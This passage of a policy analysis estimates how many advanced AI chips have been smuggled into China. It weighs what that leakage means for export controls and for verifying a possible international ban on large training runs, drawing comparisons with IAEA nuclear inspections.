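The argument that controls help China is stronger for software, which needs no EUV machines. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Developers who can't get Western chips have to help find and fix the bugs in the Chinese tools. So the controls probably strengthen China's industry in the long run, but manufacturing limits keep its output small until at least 2028.

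Beijing's treatment of the H200 also weakens the case for selling to China in order to keep it dependent. The United States approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of these chips, but Grunewald estimates that the Chinese government had let only about 40,000 into the mainland. Earlier American controls may well have made Beijing cautious, and it has been no less cautious since the United States lifted them.

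### What happened when the H20 disappeared

The H20 ban of April 2025 gives some idea of what buyers do when they lose one source of chips. Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million H20s in China by then. If sales began in early 2024, that was around 100,000 a month, so a quarter without sales cut supply by about 300,000 chips, or 45,000 H100-equivalents.

The Financial Times report that put smuggling in that quarter at $1 billion or more found that the B200 was the most popular chip. At $50,000 to $60,000 each, $1 billion would buy 17,000 to 20,000 B200s, or 42,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents. On ChinaTalk's figures, smugglers had already been moving an average of 35,000 H100-equivalents a quarter in 2024, so the increase was only 7,000 to 15,000. That is between a sixth and a third of the computing power lost to the ban, although the total smuggled was enough to cover all of it. Some of the increase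 would probably have happened without the ban, because Blackwell chips were becoming easier to get at the same time. But the true increase could have been larger, because $1 billion is a minimum.

The replacement was much worse for running finished models, which often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. A B200's memory is about twice as fast as an H20's, so 20,000 B200s would have supplied only about an eighth of the memory speed of the missing 300,000 H20s. Companies that had used H20s to serve customers had to turn to Chinese chips and data centres abroad for most of the missing capacity.

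The ban's effect on the price of smuggled chips is uncertain because there is no good monthly record of prices in 2025. More buyers competing for the same smuggled chips should have raised the price. H200 quotes in October 2026 fit that pattern, since they rose while Beijing held back legal supply.

The November 2026 rule could have a bigger effect than the H20 ban. If it eventually removed half of the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent, they would want to replace about 500,000, slightly more than smugglers moved in 2025. Chinese factories couldn't make that many quickly, and new licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries should make smuggling harder just as demand for it rises. Beijing could ease much of the shortage by admitting the H200s in Hong Kong. If there are 600,000 of them, they would more than cover the loss, and buyers would have less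 reason to pay smugglers.

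## How much leakage can controls on chips bear?

How much leakage the controls can bear depends on their purpose. A government that only wants to limit a rival's total computing capacity can tolerate a leak of a few per cent of the world's chips. If it wants to keep the rival from building the largest clusters, it can tolerate more, provided the leaked chips stay scattered. But an agreement that banned certain training worldwide could fail even if less than half a per cent of the world's chips went missing.

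### The leak and the world's stock

Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That implies a stock of

660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier count of "more than 15 million", which would make the leak at most 4.4 per cent.

The number of smuggled chips grew along with the total stock. If it had stayed fixed, the leak would have mattered less each year. The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI, which implies that it was about 7 million H100-equivalents at the start of that year. Smugglers had moved about 159,000 H100-equivalents by then, or roughly 2 per cent of the stock. These estimates are too rough to prove that the smuggled share rose, but they don't suggest that it fell.

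The true leak may also be larger. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power for 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 kilowatts each. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 950,000 H100-equivalents, and more if many of the chips were Blackwells. That total is within Epoch AI's interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million and may include chips smuggled in 2026.

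### Holding down total capacity

About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. If that share held at the end of 2025, America had about 16 million H100-equivalents, and the smuggled chips equalled only 4 per cent of that total. China had about 1.2 million, not counting smuggled chips, so the same chips made a large difference there.

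| Smuggled H100-equivalents | China's total | American capacity as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 13 |
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 11 |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 8.5 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 5.7 |

If Washington had aimed for a tenfold lead, it could have tolerated about 380,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. At the median estimate, smuggling put China about six months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, assuming its capacity would have grown 2.5-fold a year without smuggling, as world sales have.

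Leakage can also be compared with the number of chips the controls kept out. In 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and a few other restricted destinations had been bringing in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies would have acquired a fifth of the world's stock without controls, they would have had 4.4 million H100-equivalents. They got 1.2 million from legal imports and domestic factories, so on that assumption the controls withheld 3.2 million. Smuggling replaced 660,000 of those, or 21 per cent. Chips rented abroad, about 1 million by ChinaTalk's estimate, replaced another 31 per cent.

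### Denying the largest clusters

The largest model a country can train depends on how many chips can work together, not on the country's total capacity. The size of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. New Carlisle was the largest at the end of 2025, with about 470,000 H100-equivalents, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has about 1.1 million.

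Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, the largest in China that Epoch AI lists, reached 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, about a year after the largest American site passed that level. Huawei's site at Horinger has 81,000, which cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The figure at New Carlisle is $50,000 each.

If one buyer had gathered all 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents in one place at the end of 2025, it would have owned the largest AI cluster in the world and needed about a gigawatt of power. Nobody seems to have done anything like this. Dealers told reporters about orders of a few hundred to a few thousand chips.

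Scattered chips are still useful. A company with 5,000 of them can serve customers with a finished model, or test ideas on small ones, about as efficiently as a company with 100,000. They are less efficient when many sites train one large model together. If the model has a trillion parameters of two bytes each, the sites have to exchange 2 terabytes every time they combine their results, which takes 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second line. If each training step takes 20 seconds and the sites combine results after every step, the chips work only 11 per cent of the time.

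Combining results every hundred steps would raise that to 93 per cent. Google DeepMind researchers described such a method, DiLoCo, in 2023 and showed that it worked on small models. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so training may need more steps or produce a slightly worse model. If such methods work well at the largest scale, controls aimed at clusters will become much less useful, and total computing capacity will matter more.

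Repairs are a smaller problem for a smuggler's customer. At the 0.45 per cent annual replacement rate found at an American supercomputing centre, a customer with 100,000 chips would have to buy about 450 replacements a year on the black market. Buying a mix of fast and slow chips also slows the work, because the fast chips have to wait for the slow ones in the same job.

For this aim, rented clusters probably matter more than smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI, DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, has had about 280,000 H100-equivalents since January 2026, more than twice as many as Zhangbei. Epoch AI doesn't say who uses it, but a Chinese company that leased a site like that would have a far larger cluster than any smuggler is known to have supplied.

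### Are leaky controls worth having?

Grunewald and Fist wrote in June 2025 that smuggling was probably happening on a scale that "significantly undermines" the American controls. Their median estimates were milder, with smuggled chips making up 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024 (with a range of 1 to 40 per cent) and 6 per cent of its capacity for running finished models. They also noted that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China on known hardware had used Chinese chips for training. This is good evidence that developers wanted Nvidia's products, but they could have bought many of those legally before the rules tightened. Epoch AI now thinks that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's capacity by the end of 2025, so Grunewald and Fist's judgement looks better supported today than when they made it.

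Neither of them took this as a reason to drop the controls. All their recommendations were for better enforcement or better information. Grunewald, writing with Avellar, still calls the controls "an indispensable tool" and argues that a check can be worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even when some smugglers get past it.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint for AI, partly because fast-growing demand makes the rules hard to enforce. It also blames changes in US policy for leaving suppliers unable to plan. Tang and Tran warn that limiting remote access involves trade-offs with commercial competitiveness and innovation. They also think selling H200s helps Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term without slowing China's effort to replace American chips.

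Government spending is a small part of what the controls cost. BIS's budget for 2026 is $235 million, whereas Nvidia's legal H20 sales to China came to about $18 billion before the ban of April 2025. Nvidia can make up much of a lost Chinese sale elsewhere during a shortage, but not during a glut. Licensing also delays honest buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil.

Smuggling lowers the benefit of the controls and leaves most of these costs in place. If the benefit is proportional to the capacity withheld, a leak of 21 per cent leaves 79 per cent of it. The controls are then worth having if their full benefit would have been at least

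1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.27

times their cost. Smuggling should therefore change the verdict only of someone who thought the controls were barely worthwhile to begin with. Adding rented chips, which bring the loss to 52 per cent, raises the required ratio to about 2.1. A supporter of the controls has more reason to worry about that figure.

Most of the disagreement is about the size of the controls' full benefit, which can't be determined from the smuggling figures. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers preserving America's lead in AI critical. Chatham House thinks both recent administrations have paid too little attention to how AI may develop beyond its current capabilities.

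Licensed US exports could also exceed smuggling if Beijing let in the 879,000 chips that BIS has approved. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that sales of three million H200s could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres. Those sales would be 4.5 times the median estimate of everything smuggled through 2025.

### Verifying a ban on certain training

If the United States, China and other countries agreed that nobody would train a model above a certain size, the relevant leakage would be the number of chips that could be used to train one in secret, whoever owned them.

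Take 100,000 H100-equivalents as an example. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and large training jobs might achieve 40 per cent of that. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the hidden chips could do

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 100,000 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard for extra government scrutiny. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A violator willing to train slowly would need far fewer chips, since 10,000 could reach 10²⁶ operations in under ten months.

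The table shows what share of the world's stock a violator would have to hide. It also shows how many random checks would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip, if a registry listed every chip and each counted as one H100-equivalent. The larger stock is 22 million after two years of 2.5-fold growth.

| Chips needed for the barred run | Share of 22 million | Checks | Share of 138 million | Checks |
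|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 6,600 | 0.007% | 41,200 |
| 100,000 | 0.45% | 660 | 0.07% | 4,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5% | 65 | 0.7% | 410 |

The tolerable share of leaked chips falls as the total stock grows, and better algorithms could make it fall faster by reducing the number of chips a given model requires. The share would stay roughly constant if the agreement barred only training runs as large as the leading companies' own, because those runs grow with the stock.

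An international body could carry out even 4,100 checks. Keeping a registry accurate enough would be harder. If 1 per cent of lawful chips were missing from their recorded places because of clerical errors or unreported repairs, 660 checks would turn up about seven innocent discrepancies and three real ones. Inspectors would have to investigate all ten before the 90 days ran out.

The chips already smuggled would be enough for six runs of 100,000 H100-equivalents each. If China joined the agreement, it would presumably have to declare them, but inspectors would struggle to judge whether the declaration was complete. The uncertainty interval for the number of smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for thirteen hidden runs of that size.

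### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

People who propose agreements on AI often look to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Advanced chips and enriched uranium are both hard to make and necessary for the activity that governments want to limit. Chip supply is more concentrated than nuclear supply. Belfield notes that each kind of dual-use good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

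Chips are also easier to count than nuclear material, because they are separate items with serial numbers. Much nuclear material is powder or liquid, which inspectors have to weigh and sample. In a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

In other ways, chips are harder to control than uranium. Uranium for most power reactors contains too little of the fissile isotope for a bomb, so inspectors can concentrate on enrichment. But the same chips that run a bank's chatbot can also train a prohibited model. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, while a chip leaves no comparable trace once removed. Catching a violator late achieves less too, because the violator can copy a finished model to another country in hours. The IAEA aims to detect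 the diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, and chip inspectors would need to work at a similar pace to stop a 90-day training run.

Chip inspectors have one long-run advantage over nuclear inspectors, because an accelerator becomes uncompetitive within several years and eventually fails, while uranium stays usable indefinitely. If a country stopped new leaks, the chips that had already leaked would lose much of their value. An agreement with a fixed limit would benefit more slowly, since old chips can still run the computations it prohibits.

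Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years. Iraq had built electromagnetic separators, a technology from the 1940s that most countries considered obsolete. The inspectors had mostly checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct and had little power to find out whether they were complete.

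In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement under which countries report much more about their nuclear industries and let inspectors visit undeclared sites at short notice. The agency also began using more environmental samples, satellite images and intelligence from member states.

A chip registry would have the same weakness if it covered only the chips that owners chose to declare. But most countries have to get advanced chips from the same few factories, whereas Iraq could make its own enriched uranium. If the registry recorded each chip at the factory, a chip that later vanished would show up as missing. The remaining risks would be chips made before the registry existed and factories outside it. Iraq's use of old technology is also a reason to watch weaker chips, since enough of them can do the same training.

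### Tracking chips for an agreement

Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors first locate the chips, through declarations and visits or by monitoring the factories, and then make sure the chips stay where they are, using cameras or the location checks described earlier. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which they think may be hard to find, especially if distributed training lets many small sites work together.

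A single cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 160 megawatts, and sites of that size are visible from space. Coloured smears left by turning fans in satellite images helped Epoch AI work out when buildings at Horinger began operating. If the same number of chips were split among twenty sites of 5,000, each site would need about 8 megawatts and look like an ordinary data centre.

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its jobs and the verifier reruns a sample on computers that both sides trust. The operator must show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a banned run, which requires very complete records. A site with a million H100-equivalents has 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million of them, or 3.2 per cent. Without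 smuggling any chips, its owner could account for 96 per cent of the chip-hours and still have enough left for the run.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to inspect countries' rules and data centres, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join. The agreement would start with unique identifiers and a registry, then add random audits and, later, features built into the chips.

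Smuggling makes access to chips a weaker reward for joining the agreement. If a country outside it can buy chips at 1.1 to 2 times the legal price, it pays more for refusing to join but can still get them. Getting hundreds of thousands of chips at once would be harder, so exclusion would still matter to a country that wanted a frontier cluster.

Any agreement would also have to withstand cheating by governments, which have more money and skill than smugglers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using export controls to test some of these methods. If BIS can't trace a server through three resellers in Malaysia, an international agency is unlikely to do better in a country whose government doesn't want it to succeed.

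### Will the leverage last?

Nvidia still supplies about two-thirds of new computing capacity, but Google now sells its chips to outsiders and OpenAI has its own. More sellers give smugglers more companies to try to buy from, though this risk is smaller for chips that stay in their designers' own data centres. Nearly all the new designs still depend on TSMC and the three big makers of high-bandwidth memory.

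A registry could therefore begin where TSMC or another packaging company joins the memory to the processor. Memory shipments could be used to check it. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could consist of 40,000 B200s, which need 320,000 stacks of memory. If the memory makers reported what they shipped and the packaging companies reported what they used, an unregistered production run of that size would leave a gap between the two totals.

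Even a concentrated supply can be poorly checked. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei got around TSMC's weak checks on its end customers. A mistake at that stage can release whole wafers of processors, many more than a dishonest reseller is likely to handle. If controls moved to memory, smugglers would have a reason to smuggle memory. Memory stacks are much smaller than servers and don't have the secret key that an accelerator can use to prove its identity.

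Chinese production will reduce some of this leverage. Epoch AI expects that by 2028, as Chinese factories make more memory, Huawei's main constraint will start shifting to the performance of each chip. The most durable control would then be the ban on selling China the extreme ultraviolet machines it needs to make better processors. That ban could make it possible to keep limiting China's total capacity for years.

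It would help much less with an agreement on training. Even if Huawei made only 1 per cent as much as Nvidia, it would produce about 185,000 H100-equivalents a quarter by the end of 2027, based on the earlier projection of Nvidia's shipments. Huawei could then supply a hidden cluster of 100,000 in less than two months, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories however well the United States guarded its own supply chain. China would have to grant that access while the United States was still trying to keep those factories technologically behind.
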